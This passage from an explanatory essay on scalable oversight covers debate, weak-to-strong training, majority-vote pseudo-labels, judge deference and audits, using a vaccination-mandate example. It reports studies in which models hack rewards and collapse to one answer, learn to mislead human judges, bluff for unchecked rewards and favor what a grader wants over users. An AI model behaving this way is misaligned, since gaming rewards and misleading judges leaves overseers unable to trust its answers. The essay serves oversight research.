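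Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many probes and adding some easy questions with known answers. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. One combination of probes tracked facts instead of political leaning. The same approach failed on online comments, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit but the probes mostly detected whether it was toxic. The researchers could tell the success from the failure only because they had the correct labels.

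## Judging the argument when the answer cannot be checked

An overseer who can't check an answer can still ask for the reasons behind it. If an AI system reports that the vaccination mandate prevented 15 deaths per million people each month, it can explain how it got that figure, and the ministry may be able to check parts of the explanation. Many methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, examine arguments in this way.

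The simplest method is critique, in which a second model lists possible mistakes in the answer and a judge decides whether the objections hold. In decomposition, the system splits its argument into smaller claims until each one is easy to check. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, combines critique and decomposition. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge.

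*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and another objects that one function returns the wrong value. The models trace through the function, disagree about one step, and end up arguing about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

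### A debate about the mandate

Suppose one model defends the figure of 15 deaths with the earlier invented synthetic control example, which uses a weighted average of "donor" countries to estimate what would have happened in the country without its mandate. A critic challenges each claim.

| Claim | Critic's challenge | Where the dispute ends |
|---|---|---|
| After the mandate, 47 people per million died each month | The country may have changed how it counts deaths | Fact: the death register and its rules |
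| The donors' average matched the country's 56 deaths before the mandate and was 62 afterwards | The calculation may be wrong | Fact: anyone can repeat it |
| No donor had a mandate | One donor required vaccination for nurses | Fact that the rule existed, assumption that it made little difference |
| Nothing else changed when the mandate began | New hospitals opened that month | Fact that they opened, assumption about how many lives they saved |
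| Without the mandate, deaths would have kept following the donors' average | The epidemic might have taken another course | Assumption: nobody can observe this |

The defender might support the last claim with a study in which unvaccinated people died twice as often as vaccinated people of the same age. The judge can look up the study. The critic replies that frail people, who are more likely to die anyway, may also be less likely to get vaccinated. The defender then calculates the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole result, and gets 3.4. The judge can check that arithmetic too, but nobody can look up whether such a cause exists. The debate therefore ends with the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding, or at least none that strong.

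In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), models calculated E-values, judged how likely hidden confounding was to explain a result away, and suggested possible confounders. Naming a specific confounder helps the judge because somebody may have data on it, while a general warning about hidden causes doesn't help because it applies to any study without randomization. Models often give only the general warning. In *RAudit* (2026), they recognized that other factors might explain an association but failed to name a specific one.

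The ministry would get a short list of assumptions instead of a single number. This is useful, but the verdict still depends on which assumptions the judge finds plausible.

### What the theory promises

Irving and his coauthors proved that a judge with little computing power can get correct answers to problems far too large to work through alone, if two powerful debaters argue in a suitable format. The debate needs to follow only one branch of the argument, because any argument for a wrong answer contains at least one false step and the honest debater can lead the judge to it. If an argument has a million steps and the debaters keep halving the disputed part, they reach a single step after 20 rounds.

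In the mathematical theory, human judgment settles the last step of the argument. That is reasonable when the step is about the version of a software library, but human judgment about how an epidemic would have gone without a mandate is only an opinion. In that case, the theory guarantees at most the answer that follows from people's opinions about the assumptions.

The original proof also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false step. Real debaters sometimes can't.

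### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard. The honest debater can only guess. After six rounds of splitting a range into ten, the chance of having guessed the right range every time is one in a million.

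This is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in debate experiments. Something similar could happen with the mandate. If one model's estimate comes from an epidemic simulation with thousands of settings, the critic may have good reason to think the total is wrong but be unable to find the bad setting.

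Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate format in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The prover gains only if the next round, or human judgment in the last round, shows that the probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.

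The estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10 percent chance. If the prover can't factor the number either, it can't tell which of these estimates is too low. If it picks at random, it will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another split of the same kind, the error is about 0.01. Since the reward is proportional to the error, the prover gets almost nothing for the obfuscated argument.

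An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the right answer to every part it might be asked about and its argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

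Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that it works. If 10 of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the 40 has only a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right is less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

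The case for the mandate needs all five claims in the table, and nobody knows whether the last one is true, so an honest prover might lose even with the correct figure. By design, some true arguments lose, but a dishonest prover can't profit on average from a false one, even if it is unstable. This guarantee covers average rewards, not every individual verdict. A July 2026 correction fixed an error in the main theorem, and experiments with language models are left to future work.

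### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, using questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, a format called consultancy. AI models also served as judges. The table shows the share of correct choices.

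| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, voting weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy from below 50 percent to 58 percent, but with only about 90 judges, that is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judges could have improved their score just by giving up a false belief and guessing. Groups that voted did better.

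Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. A ministry would let the model argue for its own answer, which researchers call open consultancy. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared AI judges with and without a critic. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its solution, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions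 from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other pairs, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge did its own checking in at least 67 percent of them without a critic, but in at most 31 percent with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's view. Rebuttals after the first critique added almost nothing.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate. The ministry couldn't run that test on questions like its own, because the test requires known answers.

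Weak judges may do better when models try to resolve their disagreement than when they argue to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. This method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did about 3 points worse than debate with two stronger ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model on mathematics. At its best, the model solved 74.7 percent of new problems, compared with 72.6 percent after training without a critic and 77.3 percent after training on the true answers.

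Some of the strongest earlier results came from questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reports that human judges were right 84 percent of the time when skilled human debaters chose excerpts to show them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was instructed to trust only quotations marked as appearing in the text. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole story, so part of that advantage probably comes from the debaters finding the right passage. Debaters have no passage that states the answer when the question is how many people would have died without the mandate.

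### Why the experimenters know the answers

Researchers have to know which statements were true to report that debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. They therefore test debate on stories, code, mathematics and settled facts. Studies of contested or causal questions also depend on known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge disputed claims after a debate or a consultation, but the claims already had accepted answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debate counterfactual questions after being given a diagram of what causes what. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests models on data from simulations whose formulas fix the true effects. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) has models judge whether the evidence in a short story supports a causal claim, not whether the claim is true.

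These tests help catch bad reasoning. But a model given the causal diagram doesn't have to decide whether a hidden confounder exists, which is what the ministry's debaters would disagree about most. None of these experiments tested debate on a real forecast or the effect of a real policy.

Scoring critiques poses a similar problem. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) used debate to find limitations that scientific papers don't mention, and scored the results against a list of known limitations. A critic that found a real flaw missing from the list would get no credit for it.

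Researchers could run a closer test by having models debate what insurance records show about a drug, then scoring the judge against a randomized trial whose results came out after the models' training. The debaters would have to argue about confounding, and the trial would show who was right about the average effect. The test still wouldn't establish whether judges can be trusted about the outcome that was never observed for an individual patient or a whole country.

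### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People can also give a model their own best answers and hope it learns to do better than they do. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on pseudo-labels from a weaker supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, using small models in place of human supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to bring it out.

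Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 true claims about a drug and marks 200 of them false at random. A model that learns the general pattern will correctly call them all true. But if the 200 mistakes are all on claims about older patients, the model is likely to learn that such claims are false, because that pattern is also simple and fits the labels better than the truth does.

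*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for a class of such problems, brief training on biased labels does not recover the true answers, even with unlimited data. Random errors can also do damage, since a model that trains on the labels for too long starts to memorize them (*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful when new questions differ from those in training.

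The ministry's experts would have learned about mandates from many of the same studies, so they would share some errors, and a strong model could learn those errors.

### How judges go wrong

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models on solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors. The best model identified the actual mistake in 77 percent of the flawed arguments about computer code, but in only 40 percent of those that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Human experts found the mistake in only 26 percent of these, partly because they often disagreed about what it was. An experiment that counts only verdicts would treat these arguments as successes, even though the same reasoning could fail on the next question.

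Judges also defer to a model that is usually right. In the *Confirmation Bias* experiment, 106 people answered two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time and the people 74 percent, or 73 percent if GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Nobody can look up the number of deaths without a mandate, so a judge who reasons this way about the ministry's question would nearly always agree with the model.

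Deference can look like successful oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model scored higher than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people were most accurate when they hadn't consulted the model at all. They may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Someone who knows 40 percent of the answers to a two-choice test and guesses the rest will score about 70 percent. If a model is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of question, using its answers instead of guessing raises the score to about 85 percent, so the person beats the model without catching any of its mistakes. When people know none of the answers, the same strategy only matches the model's accuracy.

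An AI assistant can raise people's average accuracy even if they do worse than they would alone whenever it is wrong. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) therefore examines cases where the assistant is right separately from cases where it is wrong.

A skilled arguer can also talk a judge into a false answer. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic often swayed it with made-up quotations. Letting the other model reply made the judge more reliable, but debate favors true answers only if the truth is easier to argue for. Carro and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it is when they had panels of three identical AI judges discuss their verdicts. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a judge who alone held the wrong one. The gap could be due to chance, and it reversed in panels made up of different models.

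### The comparison with science

A defender of these methods can reply that science has often reached truths that nobody could check at first. For example, no one could randomly assign people to smoke for decades. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues examined the claim that some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers got the disease about nine times as often as nonsmokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could identify one. Cornfield and his colleagues still had to assume that no such trait existed, but that assumption was hard to doubt and turned out to be correct.

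Later evidence did a lot to confirm that smoking causes lung cancer, though. People who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, and lung cancer rates fell in countries where smoking had declined. Without such evidence, expert judges can be wrong for a long time. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until measurements of the ocean floor changed their minds in the 1960s.

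Peer review resembles a judge reading arguments, and its record is mixed when no later experiments test the claims. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. About 97 percent of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Mathematics does much better without experiments because people or computers can check every step of a proof, but such checks don't help with a claim about the world that rests on an untested assumption.

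The prospect of later experiments also affects how scientists argue, because someone who defends a false theory risks a public refutation in ten years. Neither a scientist nor an AI debater faces that risk on a question that no experiment will ever settle.

Scientists accept some claims they can't check directly, such as estimates of the temperature at the center of the sun, because the theories behind them have passed tests elsewhere. Parts of the mandate question can also be tested elsewhere. Trials can measure how well a vaccine works, and studies of households can measure how easily the disease spreads. It is much harder to test how many people would have chosen vaccination without the mandate, or how careful everyone would have been, so on those points the judge has little besides the debaters' arguments.

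## How a reward stops tracking the truth

A developer could use any of the scores from the last three sections as a training reward. A model would earn it by agreeing with its peers, being consistent or convincing a judge. Training would then raise the score, but whether the answers also became more accurate would depend on what causes the score's errors.

### Two worlds, one reward

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether a patient who took a drug and recovered had needed the drug. The answer is no if he would have recovered without it, and yes if he would not have. Everything anyone has recorded, about him and about everyone else, is the same in both cases.

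1. A program computes the reward from these records and from the answers that models give.
2. The records are the same in both worlds, so any given answer earns the same reward in both.
3. Training changes a model only in response to its rewards. With the same random draws, it therefore produces the same model in both worlds.
4. If that model says yes with probability q, it is right with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other. In at least one of them, it does no better than a coin toss.

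Adding a judge, a panel of peers or a consistency check does not make the reward track the truth, because they all work from the same records and answers. The model may still reach the true answer, through luck or because the developer made an assumption that happened to be right. But the same training would have produced the same answer if the assumption had been false.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for automatic checkers that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. Their overseer sees every question, answer and verdict from training, along with the model's internal probabilities. If two accounts of which accepted answers are right both fit the checker's verdicts, these data are the same under both. No monitoring program that relies on them can tell whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. No adjustment to training can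 guarantee that accepted wrong answers become rarer without right ones becoming rarer too, because the two groups swap places under the other account.

The argument applies only to worlds that produce identical observations. If a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in one world and has no effect on it in another, a trial will give different results in each, and a reward based on the trial can favor the truth. Trials can also make one answer about the patient much more likely than the other. If 97 percent of people recover with the drug and 95 percent without it, at most about 5 percent of those who took it and recovered would not have recovered without it.

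### Random and systematic errors

A reward can also depend on the truth but measure it badly. Suppose the ministry's mandate prevented 15 deaths per million people each month. In each round of training, a new study estimates this number, and the model's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the estimate.

If the studies have only random errors, with a standard deviation of 5, the expected penalty for reporting x is (x − 15)² + 25. This is lowest at 15, the true value, so the model still learns to report it, though it takes more rounds. If every study is also 7 too high, the expected penalty is (x − 22)² + 25, and the model learns to report 22.

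Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to a set of rules. Their checker had a systematic error because it looked only at the last two digits of an answer. Each question came with a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

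### Training on the majority's answer

Researchers can use majority voting, instead of a deliberately faulty checker, to measure how a reward stops tracking the truth. The model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes a pseudo-label. Each attempt that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward. Researchers usually test this on mathematics problems, where they know the true answers and can withhold them from training.

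Majority labels contain both kinds of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. With few attempts, the wrong answer can win by luck, and more attempts fix that. But if the model favors the wrong answer, more attempts make the label more reliably wrong:

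| Attempts per question | Chance the label is right if each attempt is right 60% of the time | Chance the label is right if each attempt is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In both columns the votes tend to split 60 to 40, so a developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which column applies.

Training on majority labels often works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, roughly doubled a model's accuracy on new competition problems this way. On their hardest training set, the model initially improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. But after 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy peaked and then fell sharply, while its reward suddenly rose.

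*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose accuracy collapsed as its reward rose. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Its average reward, which apparently included a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end it was answering "1" to nearly every problem, which was the correct answer for about 2.4 percent of them. In one example it correctly worked out that a sum was −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

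The collapse feeds on itself:

1. On some problems, "1" happens to be the most common answer, so training makes it more likely.
2. The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so "1" becomes slightly more likely on all of them.
3. It therefore wins the vote on more problems, and training makes it more likely again.
4. Once every attempt says "1", they all get the same reward, and training has no differences left to learn from. If an attempt occasionally says something else, it loses the vote and training discourages it.

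Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but it does little to stop the model from learning to give false answers that earn a high reward. The penalty adds up over every word the model writes, so changing only the final answer adds very little to it compared with changing a page of reasoning.

Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from a fixed earlier model were more stable. They had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and used them as the training labels. Accuracy reached about the same level as with constantly updated labels, without the collapse, probably because the loop breaks at step 3. The stored labels stay the same however often the new model outputs "1", so that answer earns a reward only on problems where the original model voted for it. But the stored labels still contain the original model's mistakes, and training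 rewards those too.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Surprisingly, majority labels can help even on problems where the majority is wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to the way training combines many problems into each update, which changes the model in the direction most of them share. In their experiments with 64 to 128 problems per update, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. The combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of 76 problems where the majority was wrong.

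Suppose each problem pushes the model one unit in the right direction, and its label error adds a push of five units. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel out. Over 100 problems, the pushes in the right direction total 100 units and the errors total about 50. Over 10,000 problems, the totals are 10,000 and about 500. If the errors all point the same way, their total is five times as large as the total push in the right direction, however many problems there are.

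Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true labels on one set of answers. In one version, they changed some labels at random. In another, they changed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The table compares the resulting updates with those from the true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means the model moves away from the truth. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

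| Share of labels changed | Changed at random | Changed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, a right answer earns the reward 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. The right answer's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but training still favors it.

The majority labels behaved like the random errors. On five models, the updates from majority labels and from true labels pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. Updates from an off-the-shelf reward model, a network trained to rate answers, scored 0.98 for agreement with those from true labels, where 1 means the same direction. That is measurably below 1 because such a model favors certain kinds of answer on every problem.

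This result covers only the beginning of training, since the runs lasted 26 steps. The errors were already adding up slightly faster than chance would predict. By step 20, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard set of 500 problems had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority labels and to 84.5 percent with true labels. In the collapse that Ye and colleagues recorded, the errors clearly shared a direction, because the same wrong answer was the majority answer on almost every problem.

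Wilson and colleagues also tried labels from a fixed earlier model. These were nearly as accurate as current majority labels but provided only 63 percent of the push toward the truth, compared with 98 percent for majority labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels did not reduce final accuracy. Fixed labels may make learning slower but more stable, though it is hard to be sure because the two groups used different models and runs of very different lengths.

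### Which kind of error to expect

Errors about unobserved outcomes are more likely to have a common cause than errors in math, where a slip in an algebra problem has little to do with a slip in a geometry problem. People who take preventive drugs often look after their health in other ways, so records can make many such drugs look better than they are. A model that relies on those records will then overestimate the benefits of one drug after another. If disappointing trials go unpublished, that pushes its errors in the same direction.

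The experiments described earlier suggest that errors within one field tend to run in the same direction, which limits how much they cancel out. The typical estimate for Facebook advertisements was far too high, and the estimates for long-run development programs were too low on average. A training set that covers many kinds of treatment might still cancel part of the error, because some biases run in opposite directions. For example, doctors give strong drugs to very sick patients, which makes those drugs look worse than they are.

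For average effects, a developer can compare a model's predictions with many trial results and see whether the errors cancel. No such check exists for the effect on a single patient. Predicting that effect requires an assumption about how each patient's outcome with the drug relates to their outcome without it, for example that the drug harms nobody. If the model uses the same wrong assumption for every patient, its errors will be in the same direction.

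Unobservable predictions therefore look more like the labels changed by a rule than those changed at random. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where people share a misconception. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

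Errors also cancel out only if enough of the majority labels are right to provide a true signal. Enough are right on mathematics problems, but nobody knows how many would be right for the ministry's question and others like it.

### Training against a judge

Judges make systematic errors too. They may prefer answers that are long, sound confident, or cite a study the judges have no time to read. Training on their ratings encourages whatever they prefer.

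*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained for human approval convinced people more often without being right more often. The human judges had only a few minutes per answer. With the trained models, they were 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about long passages, and 18 points more likely to accept wrong answers to programming problems.

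Automatic judges can fail much faster. Ye and colleagues tested three judges trained to rate each step of a solution, which should make them harder to exploit than a vote on the final answer. The model they trained with these judges started at about 53 percent accuracy, and within 40 training steps it had fallen to 2.2 percent with one judge and to zero with the other two. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts after a debate, it did almost as well as a model trained on true answers.

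Training may teach a model not only one judge's weaknesses but also a general tendency to do what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

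Tests on questions with known answers may not distinguish a model that reports its best estimate from one that has learned to give whatever its grader rewards. On those questions the grader rewards the truth, so the second model will be accurate and could get exactly the same scores as the first. The two would differ only on questions like the doctor's, where the grader is a judge who doesn't know the answer.

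### Random audits

If someone can find the true answer at a high cost, the developer can pay that cost on a random sample of questions and let a judge rate the rest. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The judge gives a convincing false answer 0.25 more than the true one. An audit replaces the judge's rating and gives the true answer 1 more than the false one. If the share of questions audited is a, the true answer's average advantage is

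a × 1 − (1 − a) × 0.25.

With audits on 10 percent of questions, this is −0.125, and training still favors the false answer. At 20 percent it is zero, and at 30 percent it is +0.125. Training therefore favors the honest answer once the developer audits more than 20 percent of questions.

Raising the stakes of each audit lowers the number of audits needed. If an audit favored the true answer by 10 instead of 1, auditing 2.5 percent of questions would be enough. But the rewards would be much noisier, as they are when a decision market depends on a few random decisions.

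In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and pushed the model away from the errors they found. This raised the share of correct answers from 2.2 to 95.2 percent. Auditing every accepted answer raised it only to 97.2 percent. The model exploited the reward mainly by copying the hint, so catching this on some questions helped with the others.

Audits helped much less in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where the mistakes were more varied. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems, using true answers for a random 20 percent of them and majority labels for the rest. Accuracy still collapsed during training. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 32.2 percent on the test problems, compared with 32.0 percent when trained without any true answers and 41.1 percent when trained with true answers for every problem.

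This may be partly because, when the majority is wrong, a majority label rewards the false answer as much as a true label rewards the true one. For the reward to favor the true answer overall on those problems, audits would have to supply true labels for more than half of them.

Wang and colleagues got better results by choosing which problems to label. They trained a small network to predict where a wrong majority label would do the most damage, obtained true answers for those problems, and dropped others whose labels seemed unreliable. With the same labeling budget of 20 percent, the model reached 37.1 percent. Training only on the problems with true answers also worked better than keeping the rest with majority labels. A developer who can audit only a few questions may therefore do better to train on those alone.

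### Paying for answers that can be checked

Sometimes only one of the possible answers can be checked. If a model calls a computer program faulty, it can prove this with an input that makes the program fail. If it calls the program correct, no test can fully confirm that. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that gives the model b for answering "correct", without checking, and r for answering "faulty" if its proof works.

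Suppose the model finds a working proof for a fraction p of faulty programs. Honesty about these programs earns more reward on average than dishonesty if p × r is greater than b. With b = 0.5 and r = 1, this holds for a model that finds proofs for 70 percent of faulty programs but not for one that finds them for 40 percent.

This rule predicted the results well in experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Most models that started well below the threshold ended up bluffing on nearly every question, but none that started above it did. Some that started slightly below it avoided this because they became better at finding proofs before bluffing became dominant. In one of the logic tasks, the right answer could still be read from a bluffing model's activations with a probe, so the model had not lost the information.

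A larger reward for proofs doesn't always help. When p × r was three times b, two models labeled about half of all correct programs faulty. An audit that rewards people for finding mistakes could similarly train a model to report mistakes that aren't there.

### Questions that no audit can reach

Random audits work only if the model can't tell which questions they will cover. Suppose half the questions are about drug trials and half are about what would have happened to particular patients. The developer audits 50 percent of the first kind and none of the second, so the overall rate is 25 percent, above the 20 percent threshold in the example. But the true answer gains 0.375 on questions about trials and loses 0.25 on questions about patients. The model can easily tell the two kinds apart, because only the patient questions are about what would have happened, so it will learn to answer truthfully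 about trials and give the answers the judge prefers about patients.

Spending more on audits doesn't help, because no auditor can find out how the patient would have fared without the drug. An auditor can check whether the model cited real studies, did the arithmetic correctly, and got the drug's average effect right. Two answers can pass all these checks and still disagree about how this patient would have fared.

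The developer then has to hope that honesty on audited questions carries over to the others. Wilson and colleagues' results give some reason for hope, since nearly all the change in a model's answer came from other problems. In their run with majority labels, the model also corrected itself on 13 of 66 hard problems that it had got wrong and hadn't trained on. But these were all mathematics problems, and a proof that works for one kind of problem often works for another. It is much less clear that a model that is honest about trial results would also be honest about a patient when a judge rewards something else.

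### Other safeguards

Randomized experiments are the best way to keep a reward tracking the truth about averages, such as a drug's average effect, because the reward can be based on trial results. But that reward depends only on the averages, so it can't teach the model which patients the drug helped.

A developer can use resolved questions to detect when a reward stops tracking the truth, as long as those questions are kept out of training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of their problems, about 170, with true answers. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same training step as accuracy on several other tests, so stopping there would have avoided the collapse. All the tests were in mathematics. If accuracy on forecasts for the 2060s started to fall before accuracy on next month's news, the developer would detect the problem too late.

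Two ways to limit how far training optimizes the reward are to stop early and to use easier questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of their problems where the model's answers agreed most, which delayed the collapse considerably. For unobservable outcomes, though, strong agreement may only mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

Developers can also stop a model from learning to raise its reward by changing only its final answer. Ye and colleagues still rewarded agreement, but they prevented training from directly adjusting the words of that answer, so the model had to change its reasoning instead. Accuracy rose from 53 to 64 percent and stayed there. But the reward still measured agreement, so this method can't correct a mistake that follows from the model's usual reasoning.

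A developer can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if the model has more than a 30 percent chance of being right. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, "I don't know" is the answer that earns a reward without a check. The model still needs questions with known answers to learn when to use it. On the doctor's question, nobody can tell whether an answer deserves the 1, so the developer would have to reward "I don't know" every time or go back to trusting a judge.

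A better target for that question is the range the evidence allows. In the trial with recovery rates of 60 and 50 percent, between 17 and 83 percent of patients who recovered on the drug had needed it. The trial data determine both ends of this range, so a program can score a model's report of them without knowing anything about the patient. The model would lose points for a range of 45 to 55 percent, which is narrower than the trial data support. A doctor might find the full range too wide to be useful, but a judge's preference for a more precise answer would no longer affect the reward.
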